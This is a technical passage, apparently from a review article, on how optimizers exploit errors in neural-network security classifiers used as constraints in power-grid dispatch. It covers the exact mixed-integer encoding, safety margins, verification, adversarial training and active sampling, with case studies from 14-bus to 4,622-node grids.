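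To build the training data, the researchers divided the generators' ranges into steps and tested combinations of settings. Large parts of the range were insecure, so they sampled again around the secure points they found. This gave 45,000 labelled points, half secure and half insecure. They used 80% for training and kept the other 9,000 for testing.

The classifier is a neural network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. It classifies a point as secure if its two outputs satisfy $z_1\ge z_2$. It classified 99% of the test points correctly.

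### Rewriting the network as linear constraints

The optimizer is a mixed-integer linear program, which means its cost and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for such programs can prove that no cheaper solution exists, up to a small tolerance. A neural network is not linear, so Murzakhanov and colleagues had to rewrite it to fit into the program.

Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum $x$ of its inputs, which is linear, and then outputs $y=\max(x,0)$, which is not. The rewriting comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). It needs a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on $x$, and it adds one variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

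$$y\ge x,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad y\le u\,a .$$

Suppose a neuron has $l=-4$ and $u=6$. If $x=2$, setting $a=0$ would require $y$ to be at least 2 and at most 0, so the solver must set $a=1$, which forces $y=2$. If $x=-3$, setting $a=1$ would require $y$ to be at least 0 and at most −3, so the solver must set $a=0$, which forces $y=0$. In both cases, $y$ equals the neuron's true output.

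The variable $a$ must be restricted to 0 or 1 for the optimizer to use exactly the classifier that scored 99% on the test set. Without this restriction, the constraints would allow any $y$ from 2 to 3.6 when $x=2$ and $a=0.6$, and the optimizer could get a dispatch accepted by using outputs that the network would never produce.

The network needs 150 of these binary variables, one for each hidden neuron, and they add computing time. *DCEmbed* (2026) notes that the number of variables grows with the size of the network and with each copy of it in the program, until solving may take too long. Murzakhanov and colleagues kept their program manageable by forcing half of the network's weights to zero during training.

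Other approaches avoid binary variables. *Optimization with Neural Network Feasibility Surrogates* (Kilwein, Jalving and colleagues, 2023) uses smooth activation functions and a nonlinear solver, which is fast but may find only a local optimum. *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a network whose output is a convex function of its inputs. If low outputs mean "stable", linear constraints can represent this network exactly.

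In the 14-bus program, the classifier enforces almost all of the security requirements. The only other constraints are limits on the generators' outputs and voltage settings, and the requirement that total generation cover demand plus line losses.

### From 99% accuracy to 52.8% secure dispatches

Murzakhanov and colleagues generated 125 random cost functions, each pricing the five generators individually at between $5 and $20 per megawatt. For each function, they found the cheapest dispatch with conventional optimal power flow and then with the classifier. The margin in the table is an extra requirement on the classifier's output, explained below.

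| Constraints in the optimizer | Average cost | Truly secure dispatches |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the intact grid | $2,425.94 | 44 of 125 (35.2%) |
| N-1 limits, without the damping requirement | $2,565.13 | 44 of 125 (35.2%) |
| Classifier, margin 0 | $2,942.83 | 66 of 125 (52.8%) |
| Classifier, margin 7 | $2,949.78 | 105 of 125 (84.0%) |
| Classifier, margin 8 | $2,950.76 | 125 of 125 (100%) |

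With a margin of 0, the classifier accepted all 125 dispatches, but 59 of them (47.2%) were insecure. Test accuracy alone gives no hint of so high a rate. An accuracy of 99% on 9,000 test points means about 90 errors. Even if all 90 were false-safe, the classifier would have accepted them together with 4,500 secure points, and the false-safe share would be

$$\frac{90}{4{,}500+90}\approx 2\% .$$

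If half of the errors were false alarms, the share of accepted points that are insecure would be 1%. Rounding makes little difference, since an accuracy of 98.5% would still give less than 3%. A random sample of 125 accepted test points should therefore contain at most two or three insecure ones. The optimizer returned 59 insecure points, a rate at least 16 times as high even under the least favourable rounding. This is exploitation in the sense used here, because the optimized dispatches violate the true constraint far more often than ordinary test points that the same classifier accepts.

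The classifier still produced a net gain of 22 secure dispatches, since only 44 were secure without it. The N-1 limits alone produced no gain. Dispatches in the second row of the table satisfy those limits by construction, so the 81 failures there must come from poor damping, which conventional optimal power flow does not account for.

For 44 cost functions, the cheapest dispatch was already secure, so the classifier was most needed for the other 81. If the 44 stayed secure under the classifier, it secured only 22 of the 81 and failed on 59, or 73%. Murzakhanov and colleagues do not report this breakdown. Some of the 44 may have become insecure, because the new program no longer contained the limits of the intact grid as equations. In that case, the classifier secured more than 22 of the 81.

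### Accuracy at the security boundary

Including the classifier raised the average cost by almost 15% over the N-1 dispatch. The optimal dispatches for many of the cost functions therefore lay on the boundary of the learned constraint. If the classifier errs equally often in both directions, about half of the solutions on that boundary fail. The failure rate of 47.2% is close to half and to the rates that Thind and colleagues measured without a margin.

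Test sets contain few points this close to the boundary. In a two-dimensional example from Kilwein and colleagues, a classifier trained on a few evenly spaced points was right 80% to 90% of the time overall, but only 50% to 60% of the time very near the boundary, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They call the overall figure misleading for this purpose because most optimal solutions have at least one active security constraint.

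The same drop occurs on larger grids. In *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees to recognize secure operating points on grids of 39 and 162 buses. They measured performance by F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when it accepts insecure points or rejects secure ones. Trees trained on evenly spread points scored 0.98 on a test set of the same kind. On points with a damping ratio between 2.9% and 3.1%, close to the 3% limit, they scored 0.67 and 0.42. Accepting every point in a balanced set would score 0.67. Trees trained mostly on points near the boundary still scored only 0.77 and 0.72 there. The 14-bus classifier may have done better at the boundary than these scores suggest, because Murzakhanov and colleagues used a network much more complex than these trees and sampled extra points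 around secure ones.

The optimizer also tends to select corners of the boundary. When the cost is linear and the accepted region has flat sides, at least one corner always has the lowest cost. If the classifier has placed a corner too far out, every cost function that points in that direction will lead to it. It is uncertain whether this effect raised the violation rate in the 14-bus study. Testing this would require comparing the optimized dispatches with random points on the learned boundary. Thind and colleagues made this comparison for their plants, but Murzakhanov and colleagues did not.

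### Other possible causes of the violations

The classifier may not have caused all 59 violations. Line losses depend nonlinearly on the dispatch, so the optimizer approximates them linearly around an earlier solution. After each solution, Murzakhanov and colleagues ran a power flow calculation, updated the losses and solved again until the losses changed by no more than 1%, which took seven rounds on average. Some generator has to make up any remaining mismatch, so the operating point they finally checked may differ slightly from the one the classifier accepted.

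The difference should be small, because losses are normally a small part of total generation and the tolerance is 1% of those losses, but even a small shift can matter for a dispatch exactly on the boundary. The results with different margins are evidence against this explanation. If tiny shifts had caused most of the violations, a small margin should have removed them, but the share of secure dispatches was still 52.8% at a margin of 3. This evidence is not conclusive, because a margin of 3 in the network's output might correspond to a very small change in megawatts. Running the classifier again on the final operating points would test the explanation directly. If it still accepted the insecure ones, the classifier would be the source of the error.

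The labels are a less likely cause. The same kind of calculation produced the labels and later checked the dispatches, so the classifier was trained and tested on the same definition of security. However, the training points lay on a grid, while the optimizer could choose any value between them.

### The margin and its cost

To make the classifier more cautious, Murzakhanov and colleagues changed its decision rule from $z_1\ge z_2$ to

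$$z_1\ge z_2+\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the margin. A larger $\epsilon$ shrinks the region of accepted points, which excludes some false-safe points near the boundary along with some secure ones.

They tried margins from 0 to 10. The share of secure dispatches jumped from 52.8% to 70.4% (22 more dispatches) between margins 3 and 4, and from 84.0% to 100% (20 more) between 7 and 8. One explanation is that many of the 125 cost functions led to the same few corners of the accepted region, so correcting one corner corrected many dispatches. If so, the study contains fewer than 125 independent tests.

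Raising the margin from 0 to 8 increased the average cost from $2,942.83 to $2,950.76, or by about 0.27%. Murzakhanov and colleagues give the extra cost as 0.033%, but this covers only the step from margin 7 to margin 8. Both figures are small compared with the 15% that the classifier itself added. Secure dispatches were therefore available for only slightly more than the insecure ones the optimizer had chosen.

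The 100% figure is less certain than it looks, because Murzakhanov and colleagues chose the margin on the same 125 cost functions they used to report the result. Among the whole-number margins they discuss, 8 was the first that worked for all 125. A new cost function might lead to a corner that none of the 125 reached and that needs a margin of 9 or more. Even 125 successes on new, independent cost functions would only show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 2.4%.

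In a new test, researchers could set the margin on one group of cost functions and count violations on another. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) reports an average of 0.22 seconds to check one operating point against all outages and the damping requirement, so checking 1,000 new dispatches would take less than four minutes. The paper also develops ways to search classifiers for errors before use.

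Networks of this type usually convert the difference $z_1-z_2$ into a probability of being secure, $1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)})$. If this one does too, a margin of 7 admits only points to which the network assigns at least a 99.9% probability of being secure. Yet 20 of the 125 dispatches at that margin (16%) were insecure, so a network that is reliable on its test data can still be badly overconfident at the points an optimizer selects.

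*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* sets the margin more systematically for learned constraints that predict a number. A second model $\hat u(x)$ estimates the likely size of the first model's error at each point. A separate calibration set then gives a factor $\hat q$, and the optimizer must keep the prediction at least $\hat q\,\hat u(x)$ inside the limit. The margin is therefore wider where the estimated error is larger. A related procedure covers classifiers.

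The method guarantees that accepted solutions satisfy the true constraint with a chosen probability. This guarantee assumes that, among truly feasible points and among truly infeasible ones, whether the optimizer's constraints accept a point is independent of whether the model's error there is within the margin. Optimization may well break this assumption. The method reached its target rates in the accompanying experiments, but Thind and colleagues tested a simpler margin and found that it covered the model's error much less often at optimized decisions than at random inputs.

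Many studies of learned constraints do not count violations after optimization. Kilwein and colleagues put security classifiers into optimal power flow on grids of 118 and 300 buses. The classifiers had test accuracies of 81% to 89% on points that were hard to classify because they were close to the security boundary. The optimizer ran about 8 to 35 times as fast as the full calculation, and its solutions differed from the exact ones by an average of 0.8% to 10%. They do not report how many of those solutions were secure. This cannot be determined from the differences, because a dispatch 1% away from the exact solution may lie on either side of the boundary.

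### A voltage model for a Cypriot neighbourhood

*Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (Panagi, Spanias and Aristidou, 2026), a more recent study, had a much milder outcome. It models a suburban low-voltage network in Cyprus with 146 nodes and 85 households. The optimizer schedules electric car charging and heat pumps over one day in 15-minute steps to minimize cost at day-ahead electricity prices. A neural network replaces the power flow equations and predicts voltages from the power each household draws or supplies.

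The neural network was trained on 30,000 scenarios from power flow simulations, with varying household demand, solar output, car charging and heat pump use. One version has 20 hidden neurons and predicts the voltage at every bus. The other has five and predicts only the lowest voltage at any bus. Both use the same kind of exact mixed-integer encoding as the 14-bus study, with one binary variable per neuron and time step, so the larger version has 1,920 binary variables and the smaller has 480.

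After optimization, Panagi and colleagues recalculated the voltages with the full equations. They used a day when 30% of households had electric cars and heat pumps, enough to push the network close to its lower voltage limit of 0.95 p.u. The larger version's estimate of the lowest voltage in the network was off by at most 0.0017 p.u. (about 0.4 volts), and the smaller version's by at most 0.0042 p.u. (just under 1 volt). The larger version's typical error was similar to its error on test data, so optimization did not noticeably increase it.

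However, the larger version's schedule violated the voltage limit four times and the smaller version's three times, mostly between 18:00 and 22:00, when demand was high. The voltage never fell below 0.949 p.u., so each violation was smaller than 0.001 p.u., or about a quarter of a volt. Panagi and colleagues consider the violations not critical because they are within the expected error of the network.

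If each violation is one 15-minute step, the rates are 4% and 3% of the day's 96 steps. They would be much higher as a share of the evening hours, when the limit was binding. Panagi and colleagues do not report how often the network wrongly predicted a safe voltage on test data, so we cannot tell from their results whether optimization made such errors more frequent. The larger version's typical error was about twice as large for the lowest voltage as for all voltages. The optimizer may have selected schedules for which the network's predictions were wrong at the bus where the limit was binding. The difference could also arise because the lowest voltages usually occur far from the transformer, where voltages vary most and are harder to predict under any schedule.

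### Why the violations were smaller

The two studies count violations differently. Murzakhanov and colleagues count a dispatch as insecure if it breaks any limit in any of the 19 situations, by any amount. Under a similar rule, both schedules in the Cypriot study would have failed, because in each the voltage left its band at some point during the day. Murzakhanov and colleagues do not report by how much the insecure dispatches broke the limits in the 14-bus system, so some of the 59 violations may have been as small as those in the Cypriot study.

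The learned quantities differ too. Voltage in a local network changes smoothly with power, and almost linearly over the normal range. Each training example also included the voltage itself, so the data showed how far each point was from the limit. The 14-bus classifier had only a yes-or-no label for each point, which combined line limits, voltage limits and damping across 19 situations. The boundary between secure and insecure points is therefore made up of pieces of many different boundaries.

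A prediction in physical units also makes it easier to choose a margin. If the model's error is at most 0.0042 p.u. at every point the optimizer may reach, raising the lower limit from 0.95 to 0.9542 removes every violation. The 14-bus classifier's margin of 8 has no physical meaning, and a newly trained network would need a new value.

A learned model can misjudge safety even when the quantity it predicts is smooth. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) sets up a search for operating points where a learned power flow model predicts a value within its limit, but the true value, computed from the power flow equations, is outside the limit by at least a chosen amount. Such points can exist even when the model's average error is low.

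Data coverage probably helped in Cyprus as well. The training scenarios varied what the optimizer controls, and the schedules could not move far beyond those scenarios because cars charge only while they are at home and heat pumps have to keep rooms comfortable. In the 14-bus grid, by contrast, the optimizer could run each generator anywhere between its minimum and maximum output, and random prices pushed it towards extreme combinations.

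The programs also differ in how much physics they keep as equations. Panagi and colleagues kept the equations for batteries, buildings and heat pumps and replaced only those for power flow. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) keeps the power flow equations too. Its optimizer searches for the pattern of disconnected lines that would force operators to cut off the most load, and a neural network estimates that amount. The equations limit the optimizer to physically possible amounts, because without them it could choose a pattern merely because the network overestimated the load cut off.

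However, the Cypriot evidence comes from only one network and one stressed operating condition, and the model left out line and transformer limits. A conventional equation-based method solved the same problem in 1.7 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for the larger neural network and 0.7 for the smaller. Panagi and colleagues found this method exact in the cases they examined, so a learned constraint was hardly necessary there.

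Xu and colleagues show that a learned stability constraint, like a learned voltage constraint, can remain reliable under optimization. They scheduled which generators should run over a day on grids of 14 and 118 buses. They constrained the generalized short-circuit ratio, which measures whether the grid is strong enough for solar and wind inverters to stay synchronized with it. They tested only ten days, spread across the year. Without a stability constraint, the schedules were unstable in 22.9% of time periods on the smaller grid and 26.7% on the larger. With a constraint learned by a convex network from 78,840 samples, they found no unstable periods on either grid.

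The convex shape may be part of the reason. The region that a convex network accepts is a single piece without holes, so it cannot include isolated pockets of falsely accepted points far from the rest. This helps only if the true stable region is also roughly convex. When Xu and colleagues reversed the network's output so that high values meant "stable", its accuracy fell to about 90%, and up to 5.6% of time periods on the larger grid were unstable.

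### What changes with a reinforcement learning agent

All these studies use a mathematical optimizer, not a reinforcement learning agent. Murzakhanov and colleagues' optimizer has the classifier's complete formula and searches the whole accepted region for each new cost function. An agent usually knows the learned constraint only through its values and gradients at the points it visits, and it improves its policy in small steps, so it may stop long before it finds the classifier error that would most improve its objective. The 47.2% rate therefore does not estimate how often an agent trained against the same classifier would violate security.

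The cause of a violation is easier to identify with the optimizer than with a reinforcement learning agent. The optimizer satisfies the learned constraint on every dispatch, so any violation must come from the classifier or another approximation in the program. An agent may also violate limits because its training is incomplete or because its constraint applies only on average. In the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, agents overloaded lines even though the simulator calculated safety costs from equations.

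An agent's action also changes the state in which it acts next, so a false-safe error may lead it into states that the training data never covered. The 14-bus study avoids this problem because its optimizer chooses one dispatch for one moment, and an error has no effect on the next decision.

Xu and colleagues' results give some direct evidence that searching more thoroughly under the same learned constraint can lead to more violations of the true limit. On the 118-bus grid, they used the less accurate network with two solution methods. One was an exact mixed-integer program, which can search the entire accepted region. The other moves in steps and searches only a cautious part of that region each time. The exact program found a solution within an hour for only 70% of the test cases. On those cases, its schedules cost an average of $9.5 million, compared with $10.9 million for the cautious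 method, but 5.6% of their time periods were unstable. The cautious method had no unstable periods.

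## Searching for a classifier's errors before it is used

Murzakhanov and colleagues did not know how often their 14-bus classifier failed until an optimizer had used it. A year earlier, *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* had described a way to look for such errors in advance. In it, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis use a solver to search near a known operating point for another point where the network's answer changes. They then run the full security calculation at that second point to check whether the new answer is wrong.

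### The question put to the solver

Take an operating point $x^{\text{ref}}$ that the network correctly classifies as safe. Each input, such as a generator's output, is on a scale from 0 (its minimum) to 1 (its maximum). Since the network classifies the point as safe, its two outputs satisfy $y_1>y_2$. The solver then works on

$$\min_x\; y_1(x)-y_2(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}}|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every input } i,$$

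using the same exact mixed-integer encoding of the network as the dispatch optimizer. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, every generator may move by up to 1% of its range, so the solver searches a small box around the starting point.

If the minimum is positive, the network classifies every point in the box as safe. Testing points one by one could not establish this, because the box contains infinitely many. The solver can also find the largest such box by finding the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the classification changes. Such a box is a certified region. From it, an operator might learn, for example, that the network accepts every dispatch with one generator between 50 and 100 megawatts and another between 30 and 80.

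If the minimum is negative, the network classifies some point in the box as insecure. That classification may be correct, because the box may cross the true security boundary. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore run the full calculation at the point the solver returned. If that point is still secure, it is an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network misclassifies.

For each box, the solver returns only the point where the network is most confident in its changed answer. That point may lie well across the true boundary, where the changed answer is correct, while a misclassified point nearer the boundary goes unchecked. The box may therefore still contain errors even if the search finds no adversarial example.

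### False alarms on the 14-bus grid

The 14-bus classifier in this study takes four generator outputs as input and is different from the one that Murzakhanov and colleagues later put into their optimizer. Its data came from 10,000 evenly spaced points, of which only 1.36% were safe. Of the 1,500 points in the test set, 15 were safe. The network accepted 12 of these and rejected the other 3, along with all 1,485 unsafe points. Its accuracy was 99.8%, but a classifier that rejected everything would have scored 99%.

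For boxes of up to 1%, the network's classification stayed correct and constant around more than 99% of the test points. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis describe three adversarial examples among the rest. In one of them, lowering all four outputs by 0.5% of their range made the network reject a dispatch that was still secure. The other two were also false alarms.

The starting point determines which kind of error the search can find. From a safe point, the solver looks for a nearby point that the network classifies as unsafe, so any error it finds is a false alarm. To find a false-safe error, it must start from an unsafe point and look for a nearby one that the network classifies as safe. Nearly all the test points were unsafe, yet the study describes no false-safe example. Its absence is weak evidence that none existed, because 1,500 boxes of this size cover less than 0.03% of the input space,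 and a dispatch optimizer can choose a point anywhere in that space.

A classifier for a 162-bus grid with 29 inputs did much worse. Its test accuracy was 90.5%, and 609 of the 3,757 test points it accepted (16%) were insecure. Besides the points it misclassified, 4.2% of test points had an adversarial example within 0.1% of the input range, and 31.6% had one within 1%. Many of these test points lay close to the security boundary, where a dispatch optimizer's solutions also tend to lie.

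### Retraining on the errors

Adversarial examples can also serve as new training data, since the full calculation has already given their true labels. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tried this only on a 9-bus grid with three generators, a wind farm and a linear power flow model. They searched the neighbourhoods of 8,500 training points and found 1,152 adversarial examples. After they added these to the training data and retrained the classifier, its accuracy on a separate test set rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test points with an adversarial example within 10% of the input range fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

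They did not compare this with adding 1,152 ordinary points from near the boundary, so the improvement may come more from the extra data than from the search. They also did not run a dispatch optimizer against the retrained network, so it is unknown whether retraining would have lowered the rate of true violations after optimization.

### A proof about the network

The network gives the same answer throughout a certified region, but that answer may be wrong. In the 9-bus study, the solver proved that a network with 80% of its weights set to zero classifies every point as secure from zero generation and zero load up to 32.7% of each input's range. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis estimated from a very large number of samples that the truly secure box ends at 31.7%. The certified region therefore contains insecure points, although the proof is correct.

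The result also depends on which inputs the solver may consider. In another test, in effect a small optimization against a learned constraint, the solver looked for the highest wind output that each of two networks would accept. The true maximum was 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity, but the solver found accepted points at 97.4% and 99.1%. It had raised the wind output with the load at zero, so another generator would have had to absorb the power. Adding the power balance as an equation removed these false-safe answers and lowered the results to 90.3% and 89.0%, slightly below the true maximum.

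### Verification on larger grids

For a 162-bus classifier with four layers of 100 neurons, the solver using the exact encoding found no answer within 50 minutes unless most of the weights were zero. Newer tools calculate bounds on the network's output instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how one of them works. The program constructs a linear function that lies below the network's output everywhere in a box of inputs. If the lowest value of this function is positive, the network's output is positive throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again, because the bounds are tighter on smaller boxes. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) built on this tool and applied it to problems including line limits under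 N-1 security.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies verification to grids of 57 to 793 buses. Its networks predict the optimal operating point from the demand at each bus, so they are not classifiers. The verifier searches for the largest possible violation at any demand between 60% and 100% of nominal. The table gives the largest voltage violations for a network on the 793-bus grid.

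| Training | Largest violation in 5,000 test points | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 p.u. | 53.0 p.u. |
| With a penalty on the certified bound | 0.05 p.u. | 0.35 p.u. |

The true worst case lies between the two columns. The bound of 53 times the nominal voltage is so large mostly because the calculation was still loose when it ran out of time. Penalizing the bound during training made it about 150 times smaller, but the largest violation in the test set rose. Even the reduced bound of 0.35 p.u. is seven times the usual 5% allowance, and Giraud and colleagues accept that it may need to fall further before operators could rely on it.

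On the 57-bus grid, after the same kind of training, the verifier proved that no line would be overloaded at any demand in the range. However, the proof applies to the voltages the network predicts, which do not quite match the actual demand. The demand implied by these voltages was off at individual buses by an average of 1.6% for active power and 3.5% for reactive power. On the 793-bus grid, the mismatch was about 15% and 28%, so the real grid could settle in a different state from the one the verifier checked.

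Another design avoids the mismatch by predicting only the generator settings and leaving the voltages to a power flow solver. The verifier cannot analyze the solver's iterations, so it cannot certify line flows or the voltages at other buses. On the 300-bus grid, penalizing the generator bounds of such a network lowered those bounds, but the largest line violation in the test set rose from 1.20 to 1.77 p.u. Each figure comes from a single worst point, so the increase may be chance.

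### Attackers and optimizers

The idea of an adversarial example comes from research on attacks. In *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, Chen, Tan and Deka (2018) consider an attacker who can alter a model's input data but cannot see the model. The attacker trains a substitute on similar data, calculates which small changes to the inputs would increase the substitute's error most, and applies them to the real inputs.

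The first attack targeted a classifier of voltage signals that had an accuracy of 97.5%. Accuracy fell to 67.5% when the attacker slightly altered 40% of the entries in each signal. Another attack raised the average error of a forecast of a building's energy use from 5.3% to 25.9%, although it changed the temperature settings in the input by only 0.35% and the occupancy figures by 2.4%.

Such an attacker falsifies the model's inputs without changing the physical system, so the correct answer stays the same. An optimizer changes the system itself. The model's inputs are accurate, but the correct answer changes with each decision, so Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis had to recalculate it. An optimizer is also not limited to points near a known one, and it minimizes cost rather than searching for errors.

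The attacks by Chen and colleagues show that errors can lie very close to ordinary data, and that separately trained models can share them. Replacing a classifier with a newly trained one may therefore leave an optimizer with some of the same false-safe points. But an optimizer would never select many of the adversarial examples, because the classifier labels false alarms unsafe and the optimizer selects a false-safe point only if it has a good objective value. The number of adversarial examples is therefore a poor predictor of the violation rate after optimization.

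Optimization can expose errors that a search for small changes would miss, because its solutions may be far from every test point. An attacker could also exploit these errors. Random generator prices were enough to produce insecure dispatches in the 14-bus dispatch study, so someone who can influence prices might cause an insecure dispatch without altering any measurement.

### Robust to ten outages

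Searching for failures can give false confidence even without a learned model. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, used the full power flow equations on grids of 14 and 57 buses. Because they used no classifier, any false confidence must come from the search.

A dispatcher chooses the operating point $x$, and an adversary chooses outages $y$, in which each line may fail fully or partly. The severity $S(x,y)$ is the generation cost plus a large penalty for violated limits. Losing every line at once would be the most severe outage but is very unlikely, so the adversary maximizes

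$$S(x,y)+\log p_0(y),$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the outage's probability before its severity is considered.

In the usual method, the adversary improves a set of 10 outages by following the gradient, the dispatcher adjusts to those 10, and they repeat this until neither can gain from a small change. The resulting dispatch had the same low cost under all 10 outages. But when Dawson and Fan tested the 14-bus dispatch on a million random outages, 17.7% were worse than any of the 10.

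Every calculation in this experiment used the true equations, but the dispatcher had fitted its decision to 10 outages, and the adversary had stopped at local optima without finding the outages that had become most harmful. A decision can overfit a finite set of checks just as it can overfit a learned model. Retraining a classifier on adversarial examples carries the same risk. Once the classifier has learned those examples, its success on them is weak evidence about the errors that remain.

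Dawson and Fan's alternative is to sample outages from the distribution

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{S(x,y)} .$$

Likely and severe outages come up most often, but the sample also includes others. To draw from this distribution, they use a method called the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which repeatedly proposes

$$y'=y+\tau\,\nabla_y\log p(y\mid x)+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,2\tau I),$$

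where $\tau$ is the step size. The gradient moves the search towards worse outages, while the random term $\eta$ allows it to leave a local optimum. The algorithm then accepts or rejects each proposal so that the samples follow the intended distribution. Dawson and Fan sample dispatches in a similar way, favouring those with low average severity over the current outages, and alternate between the two.

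This took 142 seconds for the 14-bus grid and 1,438 seconds for the 57-bus grid, about ten times as long for a grid four times the size. None of the random outages was worse than the worst one the method had predicted. This doesn't by itself show that the dispatch was good, because a prediction of a very severe outage would usually pass the same test. But the 14-bus dispatch had 7 to 11 times fewer failures than the earlier one at each number of lines lost, from one to four. Its average generation cost was higher.

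### Adversarial training on 4,622 nodes

*Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Donti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) applied a gradient-based adversary to a much larger grid, with 4,622 nodes and 6,133 components that could fail. There are more than 38 billion combinations in which three of these components fail together. To avoid listing them, Donti and colleagues let each component fail by any fraction between 0 and 1, with the fractions adding up to at most 3. The adversary takes up to 10 gradient steps through the power flow equations, the dispatcher takes one step in response, and the cycle repeats. The whole process took 21 minutes on a laptop.

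They compared the result with an ordinary optimal power flow, which ignores outages, and with PowerModels, an open-source program that accounts for single outages. The table shows how many of the tested outages led to violations.

| Method | One component lost (6,133 tests) | Two lost (359,712 tests) | Three lost (428,730 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal power flow | 59 (0.96%) | 10,572 (2.9%) | 4,086 (0.95%) |
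| PowerModels | 37 (0.60%) | 4,005 (1.1%) | 5,391 (1.3%) |
| Adversarial training | 36 (0.59%) | 3,580 (1.0%) | 1,122 (0.26%) |

PowerModels did almost as well as adversarial training when one or two components failed. But with three failures, it had about a third more violations than the dispatch that ignored outages. This could be another case of overfitting to a list of outages, although Donti and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

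Adversarial training had the fewest violations in every column, but 191 of its 1,122 triple-outage violations were ones the ordinary dispatch had avoided. If the random sample is representative, about 100 million triple outages would still cause a violation. Some of these are unavoidable, because losing certain components cuts off part of the grid. Donti and colleagues do not report how the random outages compared with the worst ones their adversary predicted, so their results do not show whether this adversary was as overoptimistic as the one on the 14-bus grid. They expect the method's success to depend heavily on how strong the attacks are.

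### New checks for each decision

An optimizer cannot overfit to checks that engineers draw at random after it has made its decision. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, uses such checks to decide which outages need a full power flow calculation. A quick linear estimate, which is not a learned model, ranks the outages by danger. The method then runs the full calculation on a random sample and uses the results to set how many of the other outages it can safely skip. In the main experiments, it aims to keep violations to at most 15% of the outages ranked as safe to skip, with 90% confidence.

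On a heavily loaded 1,354-bus grid, 33.5% of the outages that the linear estimate alone marked as safe would have overloaded a line. A 10% margin did not help (33.6%), because the estimate predicted no overload at all for most of the dangerous outages. A threshold fitted to past data did worse, at 67.1%. With random checks of each new operating point, the rate was 1.1%, and the method ran 47% of the full calculations.

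In a separate test on a 300-bus grid, Manoharan replaced the usual dispatch rule with an optimizer that minimized cost without considering outages. The share of outages that caused an overload rose from 30% to 61%. A threshold fitted under the old rule gave a violation rate of 16.6%. The random checks gave a rate of 4.3% but now required 84% of the full calculations. The guarantee holds however the optimizer chose the operating point, but it covers only line overloads. It also limits only the overall share of skipped outages that cause an overload, so any individual skipped outage may still overload a line.

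## Keeping the optimizer where the learned constraint is accurate

Manoharan's random checks happen after the optimizer has made its decision. Other methods try to keep the optimizer away from false-safe points beforehand. Engineers can train the model on more data near its boundary, confine the optimizer to the region the data cover, or add a margin that grows with the model's expected error.

### Sampling near the frequency limit

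When a large generator fails, the grid's frequency drops until the other generators make up the lost power. If the lowest point, called the nadir, is too low, relays automatically disconnect customers. Unit commitment is the problem of deciding which generators to run in each period of the day. In *Encoding Frequency Constraints in Preventive Unit Commitment Using Deep Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) looked for the cheapest schedule that would keep the frequency above 59 Hz, a drop of at most 1 Hz, if the generator with the highest output failed. They used a 39-bus test grid with four wind farms.

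The optimizer contained two neural networks, encoded exactly as in the 14-bus study. One predicted the nadir from the list of running generators and the size and location of the loss. The other predicted whether the grid would stay stable.

An error of 0.2 Hz does no harm if the true nadir is 59.6 Hz, but it can change the decision if the true nadir is 58.9 Hz. Zhang and colleagues therefore wanted most of their training points to lie near the limit, but they could only find a point's nadir by simulating it, which took about 2.5 seconds. Their method, region-of-interest active sampling, uses a classifier to predict which points are worth simulating.

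They began with 5,000 operating points without labels, simulated a small portion of them, and trained the classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that a point's nadir is above the limit. They then ranked the remaining points by the entropy of this estimate,

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest when the classifier is least certain. It is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and only 0.20 at $p=0.95$. They simulated the 100 points with the highest entropy, added the results to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. The simulated points also became the training data for the network that predicts the nadir.

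Many simulations gave no usable nadir label because the grid became unstable after the generator failed. This happened for more than 50% of randomly chosen points but only about 25% of actively chosen ones.

The table compares networks trained on random and on active samples. Both were tested on new, randomly drawn points.

| Test points | Mean error, random | Mean error, active | Largest error, random | Largest error, active |
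|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency drop of at most 1.2 Hz | 0.045 Hz | 0.031 Hz | 0.254 Hz | 0.181 Hz |
| All stable points | 0.049 Hz | 0.040 Hz | 0.293 Hz | 0.388 Hz |

Active sampling reduced the mean error in both rows, but over the full range it increased the largest error by a third. Zhang and colleagues consider this harmless because the error occurred far from the limit, where the constraint would reject the point anyway. That holds only if the error is pessimistic or the point is far enough below the limit. An optimistic error of 0.388 Hz would make a true nadir of 58.7 Hz look like 59.09 Hz, and the optimizer would accept it.

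### The schedules in simulation

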